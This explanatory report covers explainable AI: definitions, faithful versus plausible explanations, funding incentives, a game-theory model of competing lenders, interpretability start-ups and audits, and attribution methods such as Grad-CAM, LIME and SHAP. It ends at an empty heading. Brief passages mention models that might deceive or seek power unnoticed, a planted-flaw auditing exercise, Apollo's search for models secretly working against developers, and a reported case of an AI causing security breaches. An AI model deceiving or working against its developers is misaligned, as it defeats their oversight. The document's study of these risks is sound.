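# Research incentives for AI transparency and explainability

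## What AI explanations are and how research on them is encouraged

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to give people understandable reasons for what AI systems do. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use systems whose developers often cannot trace why they produced a particular output. Governments, foundations, companies and universities use money, laws, access to models and professional credit to encourage researchers to change that.

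Lending is a common example in the field. A bank runs a loan application through a machine-learning model, a program that uses patterns found in past borrowers' records instead of rules written by a programmer. The model uses details such as the applicant's income, age and address to compute a score for the risk of default, say 0.794. This is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan.

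What counts as an explanation of this refusal depends on who is asking. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against them and, as *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) adds, what they could do to get a different answer in future. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) gives the example of telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. The bank's loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model, so they need to know that 0.794 means high risk and whether that verdict makes sense for this applicant. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds a regulator, who wants to find out whether the model has learned to link a foreign birthplace with high risk, and the model's developer, who needs to know which internal variables carry the inputs through to the output in order to repair the model efficiently.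 Zednik also points out that several of these people do not need anyone to look inside the model. The applicant and the regulator care about actual income and birthplace, and hardly at all about the variables that represent them.

A list of a model's inputs can leave a regulator's question unanswered. In 2019, women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026) uses this case to show what is at stake. Because gender was not an explicit input, no ranking of the model's inputs could have shown that gender was the cause.

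### From written rules to neural networks

Early AI systems were easier to explain. In the 1970s, a doctor using MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on infections, could type "why" and see the rule it was applying, because people had written the rules. Machine learning replaced written rules with learned numbers. From about 2016, researchers published a series of methods for explaining such models after the fact, and since 2020 much of the work has moved to the internal computations of neural networks.

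A neural network is a long series of calculations arranged in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. In the bank's case, the first layer receives the applicant's details as numbers and the last one outputs the risk.

The weights are the network's settings. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with what past borrowers did and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights stay the same for every applicant. Activations are the intermediate numbers the units produce for one applicant, so they change with each application. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is also a neural network, usually with billions of weights. Its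 inputs are pieces of text, and its output is a probability for each possible next piece.

Developers can usually read every weight in a neural network, but this helps them less than one might expect. Zednik notes that they choose the general design, the training method and the data, but not the weights' final values, which interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow an input through to an output. Networks also form representations of abstract properties that do not match any single weight.

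### Terms, and who uses them differently

Transparency is the degree to which outsiders can find out what an AI system is, how its developers made it and how it reaches its outputs. Explainability is the degree to which anyone can give the reasons for its outputs in a way people understand. A system can be very transparent but hard to explain. For example, a bank could publish its model's weights, training data and test results, and a rejected applicant might still not know the reason for the decision. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

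Many researchers make these distinctions differently, or not at all. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) found that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others use the terms interchangeably. Seven of the 15 people in industry and academia questioned for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) treated the terms as interchangeable. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, use interpretability to mean a quality of the model itself, namely how easily a person can understand its logic.

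Physicists use these terms more strictly. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if people can understand or approximate its inner workings, and explainable only if they can also connect those workings to existing knowledge of the subject. In the loan example, the model would be interpretable if people could follow its arithmetic, and explainable only if they could also match that arithmetic to what economists know about why people default. On this view, a model can't be explainable unless it is at least partly interpretable.

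Official definitions also differ, and their wording can determine what a bank has to produce. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found no commonly agreed definition in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper. US regulators define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks that the people affected be able to understand how the system reached the outcome. A technical document that no applicant could understand might meet the US definition but would fail the OECD's.

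The distinction between local and global explanations is less disputed. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as this refusal, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. The applicant needs a local explanation, but a regulator looking for discrimination also needs a global one, because a single refusal cannot show a pattern.

The other distinction concerns where the explanation comes from. An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough for people to follow its calculation directly. A small decision tree, for example, is a short series of questions (is the income over £50,000?), and each path through them ends in an estimated chance of default, so the path is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards for a model that wasn't built to be understood, for instance by changing the applicant's details one at a time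 and recording how the estimated risk changes. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer inherently interpretable models wherever feasible, but for many modern models, including language models, no such design is known. They reserve "interpretable" for models with built-in simplicity, which can confuse newcomers because "mechanistic interpretability", the established term for analysing a network's internal computations, refers to a post-hoc method.

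### Faithful, plausible, useful

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong because it is separate from the calculation it describes. Its faithfulness is how well it matches what actually caused the output, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. An explanation can be faithful even when the model's reasoning is bad. If a model refuses people for a foolish reason, the faithful explanation gives that reason, and it may well sound less convincing than an invented one.

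*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a standard reference for the distinction, gives an example of plausibility without faithfulness. Developers train a second program on explanations that people wrote, then use it to produce similar text for the decisions of a first program. The text reads well but is not guaranteed to match what the first program computed. Banks could easily find this approach attractive. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* suggests that where past loan officers recorded their reasons, a system could learn to give explanations in the same form and language. Loan officers would find such explanations familiar, but this familiarity is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

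Even with full access to a model, the question of what caused its output can have more than one answer. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example based on the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. In it, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. A procedure proposed by a US bank splits the joint effect equally, 2 points to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed item. If that figure was a mistake in the records, an applicant reading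 the notice would have no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by what correcting it would achieve is also unreliable. If either of two flaws is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither flaw gets any blame. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation claims and what it is for. That seems right for the loan notice, whose purposes include helping people find errors and improve their applications.

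People can also misuse accurate explanations. In *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 adults five made-up credit decisions, some of them wrong, and paid them for each correct judgement. Participants received one of four kinds of explanation at random. Those who saw more of the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident judging its decisions, but on average judged them worse. A plain overview of the data available to the algorithm worked best overall, although it made people worse at noticing that an input was incorrect. The algorithm was simple and the applicants imaginary, so real borrowers might behave differently, but the result suggests that asking people whether they like an explanation is not enough to evaluate it.

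### Kinds of incentive

What triggers the reward largely determines whether an incentive encourages faithful and useful explanations or only convincing ones. Push funding pays for research effort in advance, while pull funding pays only for a result. Laws, access and reputation encourage research in other ways.

| Incentive | Who pays | What triggers the reward | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
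| Push funding, such as grants | Governments and foundations, in advance | A proposal that reviewers find convincing | Mainly the funder |
| Pull funding, such as prizes and promised purchases | A sponsor or buyer, afterwards | A result that passes a stated test | The researchers, who have already spent their own time and money |
| Legal duties | The company under the duty, and indirectly its customers | Compliance, which keeps the company in the market and clear of penalties | The company |
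| Access to models and computing power | AI companies and public computing centres | An accepted application | The provider loses computing time, the researchers their labour |
| Academic recognition | Universities and conferences, in jobs, publication and prestige | Acceptance by reviewers, then citations | The researcher |

Push funding suits work that may well fail. For example, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 call from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, covers 80% of a project's cost, and UKRI does not expect every project to succeed. Its weakness is that funders pay before anyone can tell whether the explanations are any good.

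Pull funding avoids paying for failures but needs a test that everyone accepts beforehand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government use grants, prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set standard). It also proposes a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing and tax credits for companies that do interpretability research. The tax credits are closer to push funding because they reward spending whether or not the research succeeds. The memo concedes that the purchasing preference requires a ranking of interpretability efforts, which is currently hard to define. In the loan notice example, a sponsor who paid for "the most faithful explanation" would first have to choose between ways of measuring faithfulness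 that can favour opposite answers.

Legal duties create demand for explanations without specifying what research should be done. American lenders, for example, must state the principal reasons for refusing credit, so a lender that uses an opaque model has a reason to pay for a method that finds them. Access to models matters most for research on their internal workings, because researchers can't examine a model's activations without its weights, and companies usually keep the weights of their leading models private.

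Academic recognition costs funders little and shapes researchers' daily work. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a study with human users. The model's labels matched the researchers' own on 88% of a small sample that they checked by hand, so the percentages are rough, but errors at that rate would not eliminate the difference between them. User studies are more common at conferences on human–computer interaction, which the survey left out.

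## What companies gain and lose by explaining their AI

Companies build most of the AI systems that people want to understand, and they have the weights, data and engineers needed to study them. But a company may spend less on explainability research than would be best for everyone, because much of the benefit goes to others.

Some of the benefit of explainability research goes to rivals, because anyone can use an explanation method once it is published. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a decision, are free software, so a bank can use them to explain why it refused a loan without paying their inventors. Economists call such methods public goods because one bank's use leaves no less for others and the inventors can't easily keep anyone out. Companies tend to underinvest in public goods because each would rather let another company pay for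 them.

Staff who leave also take knowledge with them. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recounts how Chris Olah began one of the first systematic attempts to work out what happens inside neural networks. Olah did this work at Google and then at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, which made it central to the company. Google and OpenAI therefore paid for the early years of research that a competitor went on to develop.

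Other benefits go to the public. If a bank discovers that its model penalises foreign-born applicants, those applicants gain most, while the bank may face a lawsuit. Amodei worries most that future models could learn to deceive people or seek power without their developers noticing. A company that caught this before release might prevent a great deal of harm, but it could not charge the people it protected.

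Explaining its AI can also hurt a company directly by giving away trade secrets. An outsider with enough examples of a model's inputs and outputs can sometimes copy it, and explanations add to what the outsider knows. However, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, knew of no case in which explanations had led to such copying.

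Fear of copying has a larger effect on research into models' internal workings, which requires access to the weights. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) complained in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that most big American developers were blocking this research by keeping their models closed. Researchers who wanted to study reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were concentrating on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because its weights were public, even though Bau and colleagues thought OpenAI's models were better. Two of the four authors had co-founded organisations that do interpretability research, so they stood to gain from more access.

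The other direct drawback is that people can game the model. Suppose a bank tells applicants that having many credit cards counts against them. Some will close a card or two, which improves their score without making them any more likely to repay. If enough people do this, the number of cards stops predicting default and the bank makes worse loans. Telling people to pay off debt is safer, because doing so lowers their risk of default. Gaming is therefore a bigger risk when a bank's model relies on signs of default rather than its causes.

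### Why companies pay for it anyway

One gain for companies is customers' trust. Mohammadi and colleagues note that people are often reluctant to use algorithms they can't interpret, so a lender that explains its decisions may win business. But trust is a poor guide to whether explanations are true. In the British credit experiment described earlier, people who saw more of an algorithm's inner workings became more confident and less accurate. A company that only wants trust benefits from that confidence whether or not it is justified.

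Debugging gives companies a better reason to want accurate explanations. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a well-known case from the 1990s, in which researchers trained a neural network to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The network rated patients who also had asthma as low-risk. These patients had survived more often in the training data, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A developer has to find the actual cause of an error like this to fix it, and a plausible but false explanation doesn't help.

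Explanations can also open up markets. Where the law requires lenders to give reasons, a company with an opaque model may be unable to sell it. Amodei gives mortgage assessment as an example and argues that opacity also keeps AI out of other financial and safety-critical work, because developers can't set firm limits on a model's errors. To meet the same demand for reasons, the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax have worked on AI models that explain low scores more clearly, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. But if buyers and regulators accept any list of reasons that looks sensible, the seller has little incentive to check that the list reflects how the model reached its decision.

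### A model of two competing lenders

Mohammadi and colleagues used game theory to study how these gains depend on competition. Their model has two firms, which can be thought of as lenders, and a policy-maker who decides how much the firms should explain. It is meant to show how a rule about explanations could change prices and quality, and it uses no data from real lenders.

Each lender's product has four features. Its quality, *q*, might be the accuracy of its AI or the speed at which it pays out. Its price is *p*. Its explanation level, *ξ* (the Greek letter xi), runs from 0 for no explanation to 1 for a full one, so explaining six of the eight factors behind a decision gives a higher level than explaining two. Its explanation method, *e*, is a position on a line from 0 to 1. Borrowers are spread evenly along the same line, and the methods closest to a borrower's position, *x*, suit that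 borrower best. For example, one person might best understand a refusal through their job history, and another through their past debts.

A borrower's utility, meaning the overall benefit they get from a lender, is:

*u* = *V* + *θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)|*x* − *e*|

Here *V* is the basic value of the loan to the borrower, and *θ*, between 0 and 1, is how much they care about quality. The last term is their loss from an explanation that suits them badly. It grows with the distance between borrower and method, and with *t*, which measures how much a bad fit matters. It shrinks as the explanation level *ξ* rises and disappears at *ξ* = 1.

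A lender's profit is:

*π* = *pd* − *βq*²

The lender earns its price *p* from its share of borrowers, *d*, and pays for quality, *q*. The cost rises with the square of *q*, so doubling quality quadruples it, and *β* sets how expensive quality is overall. The formula doesn't include a cost for providing explanations.

The policy-maker first picks an explanation level that maximises total welfare, which is the lenders' profits plus the borrowers' utility. The lenders then make three decisions in turn, starting with the one that is hardest to reverse:

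1. Each lender decides whether to explain at the chosen level or not at all. If explanation is mandatory, it has no choice.
2. Each lender sets its quality.
3. Each lender sets its price.

At every stage both lenders foresee what will follow, so Mohammadi and colleagues solve the game backwards, from prices to quality to explanations.

### Why a full mandate can backfire

Suppose the lenders use different methods, one at each end of the line, and the law makes both explain at the same level. Borrowers near one end prefer the lender there, so that lender can charge them more without losing them. As the explanation level rises, both lenders' explanations become good enough for everyone and this preference weakens, so the lenders have to compete on price.

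When the two lenders choose the same quality, the equations give each a price of *t*(1 − *ξ*) and a profit of *t*(1 − *ξ*)/2 − 1/(144*β*). The table shows the results for *t* = 72 and *β* = 1/144, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Explanation level | Price | Profit of each lender | Borrowers' average loss from badly fitting explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 35 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 17 | 9 |
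| 0.9 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Borrowers benefit from each increase in explanation as long as the lenders stay in business, because borrowers pay less and get better explanations. At full explanation, the price falls to zero, but each lender still pays 1 for quality. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that both lenders would leave the market and borrowers would have no one to borrow from. They therefore advise the policy-maker to require only partial explanations in such markets.

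Optional explanation can soften price competition by letting the lenders differ. Suppose both use the same method, in the middle of the line, but only one explains. That lender attracts the borrowers towards the ends, whose cases the method suits badly and who gain most from a higher level of explanation. The other keeps the borrowers in the middle, who gain little. A small price cut by either lender then takes fewer borrowers from its rival, and both lenders' profits rise with the explanation level.

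With different methods, only the higher-quality lender chooses to explain, and only if the policy-maker sets the level above 1 − 1/(36*βt*), about 0.94 in the example. It then raises its quality and price and gains customers, while the other lender lowers its own quality and price and loses profit.

Despite the paper's title, Mohammadi and colleagues find that requiring a well-chosen level of explanation generally leaves society at least as well off as making explanation optional. The two do equally well when *βt* is small, because borrowers then choose mainly on quality and both lenders explain without being forced to. They warn mainly against requiring full explanation.

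The paper also examines what lenders would do without a policy-maker. Where lenders use different methods and borrowers choose mainly on explanations, both lenders settle on the same level of explanation, about 0.94 in the example, even though explaining more would cost them nothing. In a simplified version with only two possible prices and two levels of quality, an unregulated market sometimes does better than a regulated one. The paper considers this version most relevant where prices are fairly standard, as in lending with similar interest rates across the market.

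### How far the result holds

The claim that full explanation can drive every company out of the market is the weakest part of the paper. In the example, each lender makes a loss because it keeps paying for quality that it can't charge for. But a lender in the model can choose zero quality at no cost, so no lender has to make a loss.

The lenders could also compete on quality. The paper works out a market in which one offers high quality at a high price and the other offers a basic loan for less. With the example's numbers, they would earn about 7.1 and 3.6 at any level of explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues rule this market out when *βt* is above 4/(9*ξ*), as it is here (0.5 against 0.44). But *t* drops out of every borrower's utility at full explanation, so it is hard to see why its size should still matter. By the paper's equations, lenders seem able to stay profitable under full explanation.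 The paper's text and formulas are also inconsistent about which market has the highest total welfare.

The starting point, *ξ* = 0, is also odd. Neither lender explains anything there, so borrowers have no explanations to compare, yet the formula makes them prefer the lender whose unused method would have suited them. This preference lets the lenders charge 72 in the first row of the table. Without it, the first steps towards explanation might make the lenders more different from each other and weaken price competition.

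Mohammadi and colleagues set the cost of explaining at zero because tools such as SHAP and LIME are free. A real bank would still have to test the explanations, train its staff and deal with applicants who dispute them. They argue in a footnote that a one-off cost would not change the result for markets where borrowers choose on quality and both lenders explain voluntarily. But lenders in those markets earn the same with explanations as without, so if explaining cost anything, both would be better off if neither did it. The argument for relying on voluntary explanation there depends on those earnings being equal.

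The model also leaves out gaming and stolen secrets. Including them would probably strengthen the advice against full explanation, though for a different reason. The more a lender revealed, the more it would lose to applicants who learned to manipulate their scores.

Mohammadi and colleagues also assume that explaining an AI system doesn't affect its quality. They cite research showing that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data such as credit records. The assumption is reasonable for lending but less so for language models, which have no simple equivalent.

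The paper's model doesn't distinguish faithful explanations from invented ones, which is its most important omission for anyone deciding what to reward. Borrowers in the model prefer more explanation when price and quality are equal, so a lender that gave false but satisfying reasons would attract just as many customers. The paper shows convincingly that explanations can change how companies compete and that a rule's effects depend on how rivals respond, but it can't show whether competition would produce explanations worth having.

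### Anthropic's target and the other large developers

Amodei's essay gives both public and commercial reasons to invest in interpretability. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which also have interpretability teams, to put more resources into the work because AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He also warns that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations, and tells competitors who dislike this to invest more themselves.

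These motives conflict. Publishing methods helps the whole field, but a company can only keep an advantage if rivals can't copy everything it does. Anthropic might help the field and keep an advantage by publishing its general methods but not how it applies them to its own models, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

The essay also sets a target that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". This is more ambitious than Amodei's forecast in the same essay, where he makes a strong bet that researchers will have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The target is hard to assess because the essay doesn't define a model problem or specify how many a reliable method could miss.

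Amodei's evidence at the time was encouraging but limited. In one exercise, an Anthropic team put a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help, but not that they would find a flaw nobody had planted.

By late 2026 developers were using such tools on commercial models, but the field still seemed some way from the target. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's staff had "scrambled" that summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. This suggests that a leading developer did not yet have a reliable scan when it needed one, though it is little evidence of Anthropic's own progress.

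### Start-ups and their customers

Large developers seldom disclose what they spend on interpretability, so the clearest figures come from start-ups. The best-funded is Goodfire, a San Francisco company that develops tools for examining and changing models' internal workings. Its chief scientist previously led a research team at Google DeepMind.

Goodfire raised $7 million in its first funding round and $50 million in a later one. In February 2026, its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, from investors including B Capital, Salesforce's venture fund and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Goodfire reported these figures itself, and press coverage such as SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) drew on its announcement.

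Anthropic has also backed Goodfire, and The Information reported that OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, later explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI.

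Goodfire's customers and partners mostly want help with research and engineering, rather than explanations for the public. The Arc Institute, a biology research centre, has used Goodfire's tools to find biological concepts in Evo 2, a model of DNA. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, is working with Goodfire on genomics models, partly in the hope of finding new signs of disease. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes Goodfire's work with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, on detecting personal information in several languages. Goodfire also sells Silico, a debugging platform that its *Build AI models the way you write software* presents as a way to see what drives a model's predictions.

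Goodfire says it has halved a language model's hallucinations, or false statements, by using information about its internal workings during training. On another product page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, the company reports correcting a model at about a ninetieth of the cost of having a second language model judge the outputs. Both figures come from Goodfire, which chose what to compare, but a customer could test the results. If changing one part of a model reliably reduces false statements, that part probably has something to do with them, although the company's explanation could still be wrong.

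Other start-ups use interpretability for narrower products. Martian, for example, sells software that sends each request to the language model likely to handle it best, so it has a commercial reason to predict how models will behave. It also sponsors a prize for interpretability research.

Customers pay these companies mainly for better models, lower costs and scientific discoveries. This gives researchers a reason to find out what really happens inside a model, but it doesn't ensure that a borrower who is refused a loan will be told what they found.

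### Reputation and outside audits

A company may also fund this research because it looks responsible. When Amodei published another long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Fortune (2026) called it partly a marketing message, though it did not accuse him of insincerity. Fortune pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety measures also make its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers want, so his warnings suited the company's brand.

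A company that explains its AI mainly to improve its reputation benefits as much from an impressive demonstration as from a correct one, and it can choose which results to publish. A team that found its explanations were wrong half the time would have little commercial reason to report it.

One reply is that outsiders can check published audits, whatever the company's motive for allowing them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire and three groups that test AI systems (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

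Some of the terms protect the auditors' independence. Apollo, which is looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers, will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises independent findings for the company and the public after six weeks of work on how OpenAI tests its models.

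Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. Readers of the findings would also want to know that OpenAI had recently considered buying Goodfire and that Anthropic is one of its backers. OpenAI's rules for the assessments include sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

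Publishing an audit lets outside researchers criticise its methods and reasoning, but repeating its tests is harder. Apollo will examine unreleased models and saved versions from different stages of training, which outside researchers don't have. They could spot a badly designed test in Apollo's report, but they would have to trust the measurements.

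## Showing which inputs led to a decision

Auditors such as Goodfire study a model's internal workings, but explaining a single decision often doesn't require this. Many methods only relate the output to the inputs, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of an X-ray. Most of these use feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed. Researchers published the best-known methods between 2013 and 2017, and some later failed simple tests.

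### Heat maps over images

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman described a simple kind, now usually called gradient saliency. Suppose a neural network has labelled a photograph "dog". The method has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and note the score for "dog".
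2. Work backwards through the layers to calculate how fast that score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. Ignore whether each gradient is positive or negative. Colour images have a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so keep the largest of the three.
4. Draw a new image in which pixels with large values are bright.

The user sees bright specks on a dark background, usually clustered around the dog. Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had not trained their network on object locations.

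A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the input. If the network's score for "dog" is already near its maximum, slightly altering the ears may not affect it, even if the ears were the reason the score was high. And because the method ignores the gradient's sign, a bright spot could mark evidence for or against "dog".

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of the same name, highlights whole regions instead. It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns. The last scanning layer produces a set of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image each pattern appears. One map might respond to pointed ears, for example. To explain the label "dog", a program does the following:

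1. It calculates how fast the "dog" score would change with each cell of each feature map.
2. It averages these gradients over all the cells in a map, which gives that map a single weight, *αₖ*.
3. It multiplies each map, *Aₖ*, by its weight, adds the results together and replaces any negative totals with zero.
4. It stretches the resulting grid over the photograph and colours it.

The third step, where ReLU is the rule that replaces negatives with zero, is:

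*L* = ReLU(Σ *αₖAₖ*)

The user sees a blurred patch of colour over the dog. If the photograph also contains a cat, asking about "cat" moves the patch to the cat. But the grid had only 14 × 14 cells in two popular networks of the time, so the patch couldn't show which details of the cat mattered. So Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the patch by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as it works back through the network. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights details such as the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

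Even a sharp heat map doesn't show how a network used the highlighted parts of an image. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes this point in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), though she notes that heat maps can help rule out irrelevant parts.

### LIME: a simple model of one decision

LIME explains a decision with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one only for inputs similar to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a method for any model at all, because it needs only the model's outputs. For a loan application, it works like this:

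1. Make thousands of copies of the application and randomly change some of the details in each.
2. Run the bank's model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the real application.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum of a few inputs that reproduces the scores as closely as possible.
5. Show the weights in that sum as a bar chart.

With text, the program removes words at random, and with images it greys out patches. Mathematically, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises:

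Σ *π*(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the complex model's score for a copy *z*, and *π*(*z*) weights that copy by its similarity to the original. The first part is the total weighted mismatch between the two models, and *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity in the simple model.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The doctor sees bars for sneezing and headache, which count towards flu, and a bar for the absence of fatigue, which counts against it.

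Charts like this can expose a model that gives correct answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on test messages from the same source. LIME showed that the program relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. In another test, 12 of 27 graduate students suspected that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

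Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models when they already knew which inputs the models used. They trained simple models to classify product reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME found over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but people need it most for complex ones.

A weighted sum poorly describes a model whose output changes sharply or erratically near the case in question. The explanation also depends on how the input is divided into pieces. For example, greying out patches can't reveal why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image.

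### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly when the players' contributions depend on one another. A player's Shapley value is their average contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Lundberg and Lee, treats a model's inputs as the players and its output as the winnings.

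Suppose a bank's model uses income and credit history to give each applicant an approval score, where higher is better. For one applicant, the score is 0.40 with neither input known, 0.60 with income only, 0.50 with credit history only and 0.90 with both. Together, the inputs raise the score by 0.50, but how much each one contributes depends on which is added first.

| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
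|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 0.20 (from 0.40 to 0.60) | 0.30 (from 0.60 to 0.90) |
| History, then income | 0.40 (from 0.50 to 0.90) | 0.10 (from 0.40 to 0.50) |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income therefore contributes 0.30 and credit history 0.20, which sum to the rise of 0.50. With more inputs, the general formula for input *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

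Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is how much the score changes when *i* is added to *S*. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. With two inputs, each share is one half, which gives the averages in the table.

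The loan officer would see a bar chart with the approval score along the bottom. A line at 0.40 marks the starting point. A bar for income runs from 0.40 to 0.70, and a bar for credit history continues from there to the final score of 0.90. An input that counted against the applicant would have a bar pointing the other way, usually in a different colour.

The chart doesn't show how the inputs interact. A model in which income always added 0.30 and history always added 0.20 would produce the same bars. Hiding the applicant's credit history would reduce that model's score from 0.90 to 0.70, but would reduce the bank's model's score to 0.60, because a good history adds more when the model also has the applicant's income.

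The explanation also depends on how the program handles an "unknown" input. Most models can't run with income left blank, so the program substitutes other applicants' incomes and averages the resulting scores. Ideally, those incomes would come from people with a similar credit history. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and draws incomes from all applicants, so the model may score a student's credit history with a surgeon's salary.

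Calculating exact values quickly becomes impractical, since 20 inputs have over a million possible combinations. SHAP programs usually estimate the values instead. One version, Kernel SHAP, uses a weighted fit like LIME's, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The inputs' scores add up to the model's output. A missing input scores zero. If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, that input's score doesn't fall. These are sensible rules for dividing the output among the inputs, but they don't address what the applicant could do to change the output.

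### Counterfactual explanations

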